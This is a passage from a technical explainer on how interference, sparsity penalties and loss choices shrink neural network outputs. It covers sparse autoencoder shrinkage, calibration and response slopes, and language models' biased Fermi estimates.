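Scaling made the output nearly as inaccurate as a constant zero, whose error is 0.398, without affecting detection. After training with the penalty, restoring the bias alone recovered most of the ranking but only part of the magnitude. The suppressed readout still had a useful score, but the ReLU had cut it off. In a related set of 100 networks, the researchers chose thresholds that gave about 1 percent false alarms. With the bias restored, the readout detected 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained B.

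A larger output does not by itself show that B has returned. Samanta and colleagues also replaced the ReLU with the absolute value of the score, which raised the output but gave an AUROC of only 0.159, far worse than chance. Because A points the opposite way, A on its own pushed the score further below zero than B did, so taking the absolute value gave A the larger output.

GELU is a smooth alternative to the ReLU that does not cut negative scores off completely. With GELU, training with the penalty reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851. The loss of ranking in the first experiment therefore came from the ReLU's cutoff, not from the outputs being small.

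Even a fully restored readout cannot always recover the strengths of the opposed features A and B, because they contribute only the difference of their strengths to the hidden vector. A at 0.3 alone contributes the same as A at 0.6 with B at 0.3, so no readout can return the right value of B in both cases.

### When other outputs weaken a feature

So far the encoder has been fixed, which guarantees that B's signal survives. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train at the same rate as the decoder, the length of B's direction fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias no longer helped, and the AUROC of a linear probe on the hidden activations fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

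An ablation showed that the effect does not require the penalty on B's output, although that penalty seems the obvious cause. The researchers took the 30 networks they had suppressed with fixed encoders, allowed the encoders to change, and trained copies of each network on different parts of the loss. The last column shows results from a more flexible probe built from decision trees.

| Further training | Length of B's direction | Linear probe AUROC | Tree probe AUROC |
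|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B in the inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, with B always zero | 0.200 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.176 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

Training only the other outputs shrank B's direction almost to zero, as long as B still occurred in the inputs. B was independent of the other features, so its cross-talk could only add error to their outputs. The average error of those outputs fell from 0.0228 to 0.0152. Training shrank a stored feature here to limit the cross-talk it caused, whereas in earlier examples it shrank a readout to limit the cross-talk it received. The loss on B's own output would normally favor a longer direction, but this branch did not include that loss.

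The third row shows that a linear probe can perform poorly even when the feature is not weak. The linear probe's AUROC for B dropped from 0.867 to 0.702 although B's direction did not change, and the tree probe still detected B almost as well as before. The directions of the other features were free to change, which could have changed how much they interfered with the linear probe's reading.

Samanta and colleagues support their explanation with a theorem. Let v be B's direction in the hidden space, σ² the variance of B, and n the number of outputs in the average. The loss on the other outputs is then

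L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where the matrix H describes how strongly each component of v disturbs those outputs. The added term is never negative. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the components of v that disturb other outputs shrink exponentially, and components that disturb nothing stay as they are. The rate is proportional to σ², so a rare feature fades more slowly than a common one of similar strength.

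The theorem requires B to be independent of the other features and have finite, nonzero variance. The rest of the network must stay fixed while v changes, and B's effect on the other outputs must be proportional to B's deviation from its average. With a ReLU, this last condition means that B must not affect which of the other outputs are switched on. The experiments do not meet all these conditions, because the decoder was also training and B could switch outputs on or off. If B were correlated with the other features, some of its interference could help predict them, and training might preserve part of its direction.

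B's signal did not disappear completely either. The tree probe had an AUROC of 0.718 when the linear probe was close to chance, so the hidden activations contained a faint trace of B that a linear function could not pick up. This trace was fragile, and the tree probe's AUROC fell to 0.506 when the researchers added noise equal to 10 percent of the activations' typical size before suppression. The same noise had reduced it only from 0.931 to 0.915 in the original networks.

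## Shrinkage added by sparse autoencoders

Unlike linear probes, sparse autoencoders need no labeled inputs, so researchers use them both to discover features and to measure how strongly each one is active. The original training method makes these measurements too low, even when no other feature interferes.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder turns a hidden vector h into a long list of activations, a, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each activation by a learned direction and adds up the results to produce a reconstruction, ĥ:

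a = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d a + b_d

Training should make ĥ resemble h while keeping few activations above zero. A count of active features provides no gradient, so the original method instead penalizes the sum of the activations, which is called the L1 penalty. The decoder's directions must keep a length of 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty without changing ĥ by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

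### A constant subtraction

Suppose that one feature is active with strength f and that the decoder has learned its direction exactly. The best activation a then minimizes

(a − f)² + c|a|

where c is the strength of the penalty. For positive a, the derivative is 2(a − f) + c, which is zero at

a = f − c/2

If f is less than c/2, the minimum is at zero. The penalty therefore subtracts c/2 from every stronger feature and removes the weaker ones. Some implementations average the squared error over the d dimensions of h, which divides the first term by d and raises the subtraction to cd/2. The feature's frequency doesn't matter, because both terms contribute to the loss only when the feature is active.

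The table uses c = 0.5, so the subtraction is 0.25.

| True strength | Activation | Share of true strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.75 | 75% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 88% |
| 4 | 3.75 | 94% |

This is the thresholded pattern of shrinkage, so no single multiplier corrects the readings.

When two active features have directions with an overlap of ρ, the same calculation subtracts c/(2(1 + ρ)) from each, as long as both activations stay positive. In the triangle of three directions in a plane, ρ is −1/2 and each active feature loses c, twice the usual amount. Directions 60 degrees apart lose only c/3. When two directions partly cancel, large activations produce a short vector, so reducing them lowers the penalty a lot and adds little error. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) argue in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that inactive directions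 in crowded dictionaries resemble active ones too closely for the L1 penalty to separate them reliably, so excluding the wrong directions also suppresses the true strengths.

### The Pythia-70m study

Wright and Sharkey drew attention to the problem in 2024. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the 512-dimensional output of each of Pythia-70m's six layers. They used a penalty of 0.002 and averaged the squared error over dimensions, so according to the formula, the penalty should subtract about 0.51 from every active feature.

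They measured shrinkage by the norm ratio, the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original vector. They then froze the encoder to keep the same features active, and refitted the decoder without the penalty, adding a scale factor for each feature.

| Layer | Norm ratio before | Norm ratio after | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 5% |
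| 3 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 10% |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 10% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12% |

On average, refitting cut the squared error by about 9 percent. It also closed 24 percent of the perplexity gap, which is how much worse the language model predicts text when reconstructions replace its own activations. The scale factors alone cut the error by 6 percent and closed 16 percent of the gap. The last layer showed almost no shrinkage as measured by the norm ratio, yet its error fell as much as any other layer's.

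The formula predicts that weak features need the largest proportional increase, and this held in layer 5, which Wright and Sharkey examined most closely. It also predicts that a feature's frequency makes no difference, but refitting scaled up frequent features more than rare ones, and this relationship remained after the researchers controlled for strength.

Wright and Sharkey suggested regression dilution as a second cause of low readings, with interference acting as noise in the encoder's input, especially for rare features. They did not test this conjecture. It also does not explain the link with frequency, since they argued that refitting the decoder could not undo an error made by the encoder.

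### Detecting a feature and estimating its size

The L1 penalty keeps the number of active features small, but it doesn't need to affect the estimates of their strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) separates choosing which features are active from estimating how strong they are. The encoder computes a gate score and a magnitude score for each feature, using the same direction but different scales and biases. If the gate score is positive, the activation is the magnitude score after a ReLU. Otherwise it is zero.

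The penalty applies only to positive gate scores. An on-off switch passes no gradient, so the gate scores are also trained to reconstruct h by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. Freezing this copy keeps the penalty from distorting the decoder's directions.

The result is equivalent to a threshold without a subtraction. With a threshold of 0.25, the feature at 0.2 in the earlier table would still be set to zero, but the other four would keep their full strength.

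Rajamanoharan and colleagues found no shrinkage in gated autoencoders trained on a one-layer language model or on Pythia-2.8B. Standard autoencoders showed more shrinkage as the penalty increased. In typical settings, gated autoencoders needed half as many active features as standard ones for a comparable reconstruction.

In a control experiment, the researchers froze a standard autoencoder and learned only a new scale and shift for each feature's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but accounted for only a small part of the gated autoencoder's improvement. The penalty had also led the standard autoencoder to learn worse directions, which larger activations could not correct.

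### Is a short reconstruction a shrunken one?

These studies had no true feature strengths to compare against, so they inferred shrinkage from the reconstructed vector. The interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned that inference in a discussion of the gated autoencoder paper. If a reconstruction has the same length as its target but points in a slightly different direction, some shortening always reduces the error.

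Suppose an activation h has length 1 and its reconstruction ĥ has length s, at an angle θ to h. The squared error is 1 − 2s cos θ + s², which for a fixed θ is smallest at s = cos θ. If the cosine is 0.9, the best reconstruction has a norm ratio of 0.9, whether or not training used a penalty.

The paper's authors replied that this was why they had not used the norm ratio. Their measure, the relative reconstruction bias γ, asks whether rescaling all the reconstructions would reduce the error. The best multiplier is 1/γ, where

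γ = E[|ĥ|²] / E[ĥ·h]

and E denotes an average over inputs. A γ below 1 means that longer reconstructions would be more accurate.

Marks also found a mistake in the paper's original formula. When the target is 1 and the reconstruction is 1/2, γ should be 0.5, but the formula gave 0.58. The authors corrected it and redrew their graph. The conclusion about gated autoencoders did not change, because the two formulas agree when γ is 1.

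Part of the disagreement came from asking two similar questions that have different answers. Marks initially asked how much to scale the target to match the reconstruction, while γ is based on scaling the reconstruction to match the target. The table compares the measures for a target of length 1.

| Reconstruction | Norm ratio | Best multiplier for the target | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
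| Cosine 0.9, same length as target | 1 | 0.9 | 1.11 |
| Cosine 0.9, best length | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cosine 0.9, half the best length | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.5 |

Only γ equals 1 whenever the reconstruction has the best length for its direction.

Even an unbiased autoencoder, with γ equal to 1, produces reconstructions that are shorter on average than the originals, because their average squared length equals that of the originals minus the average squared error. In the Pythia-70m results, layer 4 has a norm ratio of 0.92 after refitting, which is roughly what an unbiased autoencoder would have if its squared error were 15 percent of the original squared length. The shortfall of 11 to 16 percent in the first five layers before refitting therefore cannot all count as shrinkage. The rise in the norm ratio of 6 to 9 percentage points after refitting is better evidence of the penalty's effect.

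A γ of 1 also doesn't mean that features are recovered at full strength. The best linear readout of the pentagon has a gain of 0.4, but its outputs have a γ of exactly 1 because that gain minimizes squared error. γ can detect further shrinkage added by a penalty, but not the shrinkage that is already optimal because of interference.

Both measures can also miss errors in small components. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction can hold up to 99.9 percent of the variance in a model's activations. If one direction held that share of the squared length, and an autoencoder reconstructed it perfectly but halved everything else, the norm ratio and γ would both round to 1.00.

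Shrinkage also varies between models. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) reports a γ of about 0.98 for autoencoders trained on a chess-playing model and about 0.80 for an Othello-playing one. Changing the form of the penalty gradually during training improved γ about as much as gating did.

### Autoencoders without the L1 penalty

Many later designs limit the number of active features directly. If each active feature adds a fixed penalty λ to the loss, whatever its strength, the best activation is a = f when f² is greater than λ and zero otherwise. Weak features still disappear, but the others are not shrunk. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that the standard ReLU encoder corresponds to an L1 penalty, while two newer activation functions, JumpReLU and TopK, correspond to a penalty on the number of active features.

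JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained it with an approximate gradient for the number of active features, partly to avoid shrinkage. TopK keeps the k largest activations, so it needs no sparsity penalty. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, chose TopK to reduce the shrinkage caused by an L1 penalty.

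*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) tested whether TopK avoids the problem. The test fixes the decoder and the set of active features for each input, then adjusts the activations to minimize the reconstruction error. If training had pushed the activations down, this adjustment should raise them. The activations rose on average in ReLU autoencoders but not in TopK ones.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) repeated the test on a small network that compressed 32 artificial features into eight dimensions. Both autoencoders activated about four features per input.

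| Autoencoder | Average change in activations | Fall in squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | +22.5% | 91.2% |
| TopK | −0.05% | 64.8% |

The L1 activations were roughly 18 percent too low for the best reconstruction. The TopK activations had no average bias, but many must have been wrong individually, since adjusting them removed almost two-thirds of the error. Regression dilution could still have pulled these activations toward their average without changing that average, so the test cannot settle Wright and Sharkey's conjecture about the encoder.

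*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step followed by a simple nonlinearity cannot always find the best sparse activations, so some error is unavoidable. The theorem does not imply that the resulting activations are underestimates.

Yin, Townsend and colleagues (*Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, 2026) tested whether a better response curve could reduce the remaining error. They replaced the fixed activation function with a trainable ratio of two polynomials, which added 20 parameters. They started from trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders and improved reconstruction in all three with the same number of active features. They also proved that if an activation's size still helps predict its error after the best overall rescaling, a curved response can improve on the rescaled JumpReLU, and on the rescaled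 TopK when k is large enough. An autoencoder with a γ of 1 can therefore still misjudge strengths systematically.

### Shared concepts that look new

Shrinkage can mislead researchers about which features a model has. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, such as a base language model and the chat model made from it. Each feature has one activation shared by both models but a separate direction in each. If shrinkage reduces the length of a feature's direction in the base model to zero, researchers may wrongly conclude that chat training created the feature.

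The L1 crosscoder penalizes each activation multiplied by the combined length of its two directions. If a feature is present in both models but weaker in the base model, this penalty can shrink its base direction to zero, just as it shrinks weak activations to zero. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) calls this "complete shrinkage."

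Researchers trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model. A feature that exists only there should not help explain the crosscoder's reconstruction error in the base model. But some of these features explained up to about half as much of the error in the base model as in the chat model, so they were apparently present in both. Others were also present in the base model, but the crosscoder had reconstructed them there from different directions.

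The error ratios were close to zero with BatchTopK, which applies TopK's limit to a whole batch so that the number of active features can vary between inputs. The crosscoder found fewer features that seemed exclusive to the chat model, but more of them were actually exclusive to it.

### Distortions that remain

A strict limit on active features can distort readings in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, trained BatchTopK autoencoders on 50 artificial features with perpendicular directions, of which 11 were active on average. When they allowed only five active features, the autoencoder learned directions that mixed correlated features. Training favored these wrong directions because they gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. The activation of a mixed direction responds to several features, so it does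 not measure the strength of any one of them. The paper argues that most commonly used sparse autoencoders allow too few active features.

Weak features also remain hard to detect. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five autoencoder designs on artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, and none recovered the features perfectly. When feature strengths varied more, every design became worse at detecting when features were active, because weak features were hard to distinguish from interference. In that setting, the L1 autoencoder learned the most accurate directions, despite its biased activations.

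TopK can also miss a strong signal if the signal is spread across many directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) proves that when a signal is spread evenly over n perpendicular directions, TopK captures at most about k(log n)/n of it. With k = 64 and n = 4,096, this is roughly 13 percent if the unknown constant factor is 1.

Some researchers have brought penalties back to make features more reproducible. Delisle and Tan found that the most important features often differed between TopK autoencoders trained from different random starting points. On GPT-2, adding an L1 penalty raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred between runs from 6.4 to 94.9 percent. The reconstruction error and the number of active features changed by less than 1 percent, so a mild penalty can apparently improve reproducibility with little loss of accuracy.

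*Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds two penalties to TopK that are meant to avoid shrinkage. One applies only to features that TopK has not selected. The other is the sum of the activations divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which stays the same when every activation is scaled equally. But lowering weak activations relative to strong ones reduces this ratio, so the penalty could still cause the autoencoder to underestimate weak features.

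Chaudhry and colleagues keep the L1 penalty but reduce it for features that are often strongly active. They also add a penalty on squared activations, which makes the encoder's task more stable but causes shrinkage of its own. For a single feature with weight w on the L1 penalty, their loss gives

a = (f − λ₁w)/(1 + 2λ₂)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the two penalties. As w approaches zero, the constant subtraction disappears and only the division remains. With λ₂ = 0.05, for example, the activation would be about 9 percent too low at every strength.

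## When a shrunken estimate is still calibrated

A response slope of 0.8 means that the output rises by 0.8 on average when the true value rises by 1. People who use a network usually know only the output and want to infer the true value from it. An output that shrinks every true value can still be the right estimate for this purpose, and scaling it up can make the estimate worse.

### Two slopes for one readout

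An output is calibrated if users can take it at face value. For a quantity, this means that among all inputs with an output of 3, the true values average 3, and the same holds for every other output. Gneiting and Resin (2021) call this conditional calibration in *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation*. For a probability, it means that events happen as often as predicted. In an example from Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, about 40 percent of the cases given a probability of 0.4 should turn out positive.

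Calibrated outputs can be uninformative. For example, a network that outputs a feature's average on every input is calibrated, even though its response slope is zero.

Suppose a feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and its readings contain independent noise with variance 0.25, perhaps from interference. If both are normally distributed, the best gain is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The response slope equals the gain, g. The calibration slope, found by regressing true values on outputs, is their covariance, g, divided by the variance of the outputs, 1.25g², which gives 0.8/g.

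| Gain | Response slope | Calibration slope | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.25 |

With a gain of 0.8, a true value of 2 produces an average output of 1.6, but the true values behind an output of 1.6 also average 1.6. Raising the gain to 1 makes the average output for a true value of 2 correct, but the true values behind an output of 2 then average only 1.6, because high readings tend to include positive noise.

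The product of the two slopes equals the squared correlation between output and true value. Rescaling the output doesn't change that correlation, so the product is 0.8 at every gain, and both slopes can be 1 only if the correlation is perfect.

Gneiting and Resin split the average error in a way that separates the effects of noise and gain:

error = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the error of the best constant output, which is 1 here. Discrimination is the part of that error that the information in the output could remove, and miscalibration is the extra error that relabeling the outputs would eliminate. The choice of gain affects only miscalibration, which is zero at a gain of 0.8 and 0.05 at the other two gains in the table. Discrimination is limited by noise and is 0.8 for all three.

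### A slope of 1 is not enough

A calibration slope of 1 does not guarantee that every output is calibrated. For example, when two opposite features in one dimension are each active with probability 0.02, the linear probe outputs −0.48, 0.02 or 0.52, and its calibration slope is exactly 1. But it outputs 0.52 only when the feature is fully active, so the true value is then always 1.

A reliability diagram, which plots the average true value for each output, shows this problem. For the probe, the three average true values are 0, about 0.0004 and 1, far from the diagonal that calibration requires. Correcting the low reading makes sense here, because relabeling 0.52 as 1 and the other outputs as 0 recovers the feature almost perfectly. With normally distributed signal and noise, by contrast, no relabeling can improve on a gain of 0.8. Two readouts can therefore have the same calibration slope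 even though only one can be improved without new information.

Being right on average is an even weaker condition than calibration. The trained pentagon's positive outputs are correct on average, but when only one feature is active at a time, an output of 0.54 always comes from a true value of 0.6, and an output of 1.09 always comes from a true value of 1.

### Missing energy in a particle detector

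Physicists have measured both slopes in a problem unrelated to superposition. A calorimeter records the energy of particles in a grid of cells, called towers, some of which may stop working. *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors* (Raj and Esha, 2026) tested ways to fill such gaps with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by gradually removing noise.

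The researchers hid a block of 8 by 8 towers in each of 1,000 simulated collisions. They used each of four methods to generate 50 possible fills per collision, then averaged the fills to estimate the mean energy in the block. As a baseline, they filled the gap with the average of the visible towers. The last column of the table is the product of the two published slopes.

| Method | Response slope | Calibration slope | Product |
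|---|---|---|---|
| DDNM | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.62 |
| RePaint | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
| DDRM | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.63 |
| Gradient guidance | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Constant fill | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.62 |

The products are almost identical, so all five estimates correlate about equally well with the true energy. Gradient guidance has the highest response slope and DDNM the lowest, but the higher slope does not make gradient guidance more informative. Its slopes imply that its estimates had about 9 percent more variance than the true energies, whereas calibrated estimates can never vary more than the truth. Checking only the average energy would have missed this problem, because the average was nearly correct, at 0.708 compared with 0.712.

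Shrinkage is unavoidable here because the visible towers do not fully determine the hidden ones. Raj and Esha show that even the best possible estimate has a response slope below 1, though its calibration slope is 1. The response slope equals the predictable share of the true energy's variance. The same ratio appears in regression dilution, but the uncertainty here comes from missing data rather than noisy readings.

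The response slope also depends on which quantity the researcher chooses. With DDNM, it rose from 0.51 to 0.74 as the hidden block grew from 6 by 6 to 12 by 12 towers, although the uncertainty about individual towers increased slightly. In a larger block, more of the unpredictable variation averages out.

A method with a calibration slope near 1 can still make other errors. DDRM overestimated the average energy, at 0.739, and its fills varied too little to reflect the real uncertainty. The test also made good calibration easier, because Raj and Esha generated the true collisions with the same diffusion model that filled the gaps. On real data, calibration would also depend on how well the model matches the detector.

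### Coverage at active and inactive sites

An overall test can also hide errors in an estimate's uncertainty. *Uncertainty calibration in Bayesian M/EEG source imaging* (Huseynov, Orabe and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that infer electrical currents in the brain from sensors outside the head. The main simulations used 204 magnetic sensors and 1,284 brain locations, five of them active by default. The methods assume that currents are centered on zero, which can pull the estimates toward zero.

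Each estimate comes with a range that should contain the true current with a stated probability, such as 95 percent. Coverage is the share of ranges that contain the true current. A method is underconfident if its coverage is higher than the stated probability and overconfident if it is lower.

Huseynov and colleagues use a simple normal model to explain how shrinkage could affect coverage. If shrinkage multiplies the average estimate by a, it multiplies the width of the range by √a, so the range shrinks proportionally less than the estimate. The table applies their model with a = 0.5 and gives true strengths in standard deviations of the assumed distribution of currents.

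| True strength | Average estimate | Coverage of a 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 96% |
| 2 | 1 | 78% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 41% |

If true strengths follow the assumed distribution, the range contains the true strength exactly 95 percent of the time, averaged over sources. Coverage is far too low for strong sources, because the range is centered on a shrunken estimate, and too high for inactive ones, because shrinking their estimates moves them toward the true value of zero.

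Active sites are so rare that they barely affect overall coverage. If the ranges covered 95.4 percent of the 1,279 inactive sites and none of the five active ones, overall coverage would still be 95 percent. Sparse features cause the same imbalance in a neural network, where an average over all outputs mostly reflects features that are absent.

Huseynov and colleagues did not measure coverage separately for active and inactive sites, so this remains a possible explanation for their results. One of their two methods had coverage well above the stated level, which they say shrinkage alone cannot explain. Adjusting the ranges using matched simulations reduced that method's median calibration error from 0.285 to 0.029. But the same adjustment applies to every site, so when it narrows ranges that are too wide on average, it also narrows those at active sites, where coverage may already be too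 low.

### Clean and crowded inputs

Interference can affect a classifier's confidence in a similar way. The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of any network.

Suppose that a network has to distinguish two equally common classes using a single reading, the evidence e. It averages +1 for class A and −1 for class B. Interference adds normally distributed noise with variance N. The log-odds of class A are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of class B. Comparing the two normal curves gives

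log-odds = [(e + 1)² − (e − 1)²]/(2N) = 2e/N

The correct gain on the evidence is therefore 2/N, so it should fall as interference grows. If N is 2 in training, the network should learn a gain of 1. Evidence of 1 then gives log-odds of 1, which is a probability of 73 percent.

Now suppose each other active feature adds 0.1 to the noise variance. Training inputs have 20 such features, cleaner inputs have 10, and more crowded inputs have 40. The network uses the gain it learned in training for all three kinds of input. The last two columns are averages over all values of the evidence.

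| Inputs | Noise variance | Correct probability at e = 1 | Network's probability at e = 1 | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | 1 | 88% | 73% | 84% | 74% |
| Training | 2 | 73% | 73% | 76% | 76% |
| More crowded | 4 | 62% | 73% | 69% | 80% |

The network is underconfident on inputs with less interference than its training data and overconfident on inputs with more. As interference increases, its average confidence rises even though its accuracy falls, because stronger noise produces more extreme evidence and the gain doesn't compensate.

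The example assumes that the network cannot adjust its gain to the amount of interference. If the number of active features can be inferred from the hidden activations, a nonlinear network could lower the gain when many features are active and avoid much of the error.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) points out that a fixed threshold, set by a negative bias, can suppress small false activations only while the total interference stays within bounds. When an input activates unusually many features, small amounts of interference can add up to more than the bias removes.

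### Why cross-entropy rewards hedging

Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident on a group of yes-or-no questions but right on only 60 percent of them. Its average loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 = 0.696

If a network is right on 60 percent of its binary predictions, lowering its confidence to 60 percent reduces the average cross-entropy loss to 0.673, the lowest value possible without new information. Lowering it further, to 50 percent, raises the loss to 0.693. Cross-entropy therefore penalizes underconfidence as well as overconfidence. When interference leaves a network with weak evidence, low confidence is the correct response.

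Statisticians call a loss "proper" if its expected value is lowest at the true probability. Squared error is one example. Błasiok and colleagues show that, for a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabeling of its outputs would lower the loss. A model can therefore be perfectly calibrated without being the best possible one.

Some models can't do the necessary relabeling. In an example from the same paper, the evidence is spread evenly from −3 to 1 for one class and from −1 to 3 for the other. The correct probability of the second class jumps from 0 to 0.5 at −1 and from 0.5 to 1 at 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve to these steps, so it is miscalibrated even when it minimizes cross-entropy. A model that always answered 0.5 would be calibrated but have a higher loss.

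Deep networks have more freedom, because a few extra layers can approximate many relabelings. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why modern networks are often well calibrated. The loss must also be low on new data, and they suspect it was not low for earlier image classifiers that overfitted small training sets.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole answers from language models. A model outputs probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so lowering its confidence in an answer means changing token probabilities before the answer is complete. They propose that training on text produces calibrated answers when the model can easily predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Their argument does not cover later training with other objectives, such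 as reinforcement learning.

Calibration also depends on which inputs the test includes. Suppose that half of the training inputs in the two-class example are clean, with a noise variance of 1, and half are crowded, with a variance of 4. If the output can depend only on the evidence, the best probability at e = 1 is 77 percent. This is right for the mixture, but too low for the clean inputs and too high for the crowded ones. Relabeling the outputs cannot fix this, because a clean and a crowded input with the same evidence have the same output. When Nakkiran and colleagues test individual sets of questions, they therefore must also assume that training has removed the easy improvements within each set.

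### Losses without this guarantee

Fourth-power error, the loss that made small networks share neurons among all their features, is not proper. Its best constant output for a feature present 2 percent of the time was 21 percent, and the same formula gives these outputs for other probabilities:

| True probability | Best output under fourth-power error |
|---|---|
| 60% | 53% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 99% | 82% |

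Each of these outputs is too close to 50 percent, even with perfect training and no interference. Replacing each output c with c³/(c³ + (1 − c)³) would restore the correct probabilities, but it would not lower the loss.

For quantities, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) gives the general condition, which goes back to work by Savage in 1971. Apart from some technical requirements, a loss always favors reporting the average only if it has the form

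φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the output, y is the true value, and φ is a convex function, one whose curve never bends downward. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives squared error. Apart from constant multiples, this is the only loss of this form that depends on nothing but the difference between output and true value, so fourth-power error cannot qualify.

Fourth-power error can still produce calibrated outputs. When signal and noise are normally distributed, the possible true values behind each reading are spread symmetrically around their average, so the same output minimizes the expected error for every even power. The best gain in the opening example is therefore 0.8 under fourth-power error too. Sparse features break this symmetry. For 100 features evenly spread over 50 dimensions, the best gain was 0.5 under squared error and 0.82 under fourth-power error. The higher gain improves the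 response slope but lowers the calibration slope from 1 to 0.5/0.82 = 0.61, so a network trained on fourth-power error can look less shrunken even though its outputs are less reliable at face value.

Squared error itself loses the guarantee if its weight depends on the true value. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* shows that the best constant then becomes the weighted average

E[y·w(y)]/E[w(y)]

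where w(y) is the weight. Suppose a feature is active 5 percent of the time and averages 0.5 when active. If the loss counts only inputs on which the feature is active, the best default rises from 0.025 to 0.5. Squared percentage error, which divides each error by the true value before squaring, has the opposite effect. For a quantity that is equally likely to be 1 or 2, it favors an output of 1.2 instead of the average, 1.5. A network trained on this loss would underestimate such quantities even if none of its features interfered.

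## Evidence from larger models

Researchers who build a small artificial network can trace a low output to interference, because they chose the features and know their values. In larger models they usually see only the outputs. An output may also be too close to an average because the model lacks a fact, the input is unfamiliar, or a late layer reduced the model's confidence, so finding shrinkage does not establish that interference caused it. Several studies have found shrinkage, but the evidence that interference causes it is indirect.

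### Estimates of unknown quantities

The clearest example comes from numerical estimates. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested 15 open-weight language models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, on 529 Fermi problems. Fermi problems are questions whose answers people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the visitors to a conference drank. The models gave about 2.5 million answers.

In every model, the error, measured in powers of ten, fell as the true value rose, with slopes from −0.21 to −0.48, so the response slopes on this logarithmic scale are between 0.52 and 0.79. The models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and the median model switched at about 10^6.3, or two million. A model with a response slope of 0.65 around that point would estimate a true value of 100 at about 3,200, and a true value of 10 billion at about 500 million. All 15 slopes were also negative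 on a second set of 500 questions from the Science Olympiad.

Half of the true answers lie between about 60 and 40 million, mostly below the switching point, so the models' average errors were positive.

The trend accounts for a modest part of the models' errors. About 91 percent of the variance in a typical model's errors came from mistakes that it repeated whenever it answered the same question. The trend explained a median of 17 percent of this repeated part, with a range of 6 to 29 percent across models. The errors of different models were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the trend was removed, so the models tend to misjudge the same questions. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7 percent, because averaging removes neither the trend nor the other repeated mistakes.

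Ordinary hedging could produce the same trend. Someone who doesn't know a quantity does well to guess between the value the evidence supports and a typical value. Human judgments of magnitude also tend toward the middle of the range, as H. L. Hollingworth described in 1910.

The calibration slope can be used to check this explanation, because perfect hedging would give a slope of 1. Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted a line that predicts the true value from a model's average estimate, again on the logarithmic scale, and found a slope below 1. The estimates were therefore still too spread out for the information they contained, even though they had moved toward the middle. Stretching them out to correct the response slope would generally make them less accurate. The fit minimized absolute rather than squared errors, so its slope isn't exactly the calibration slope defined earlier, but it suggests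 that the models hedge too little.

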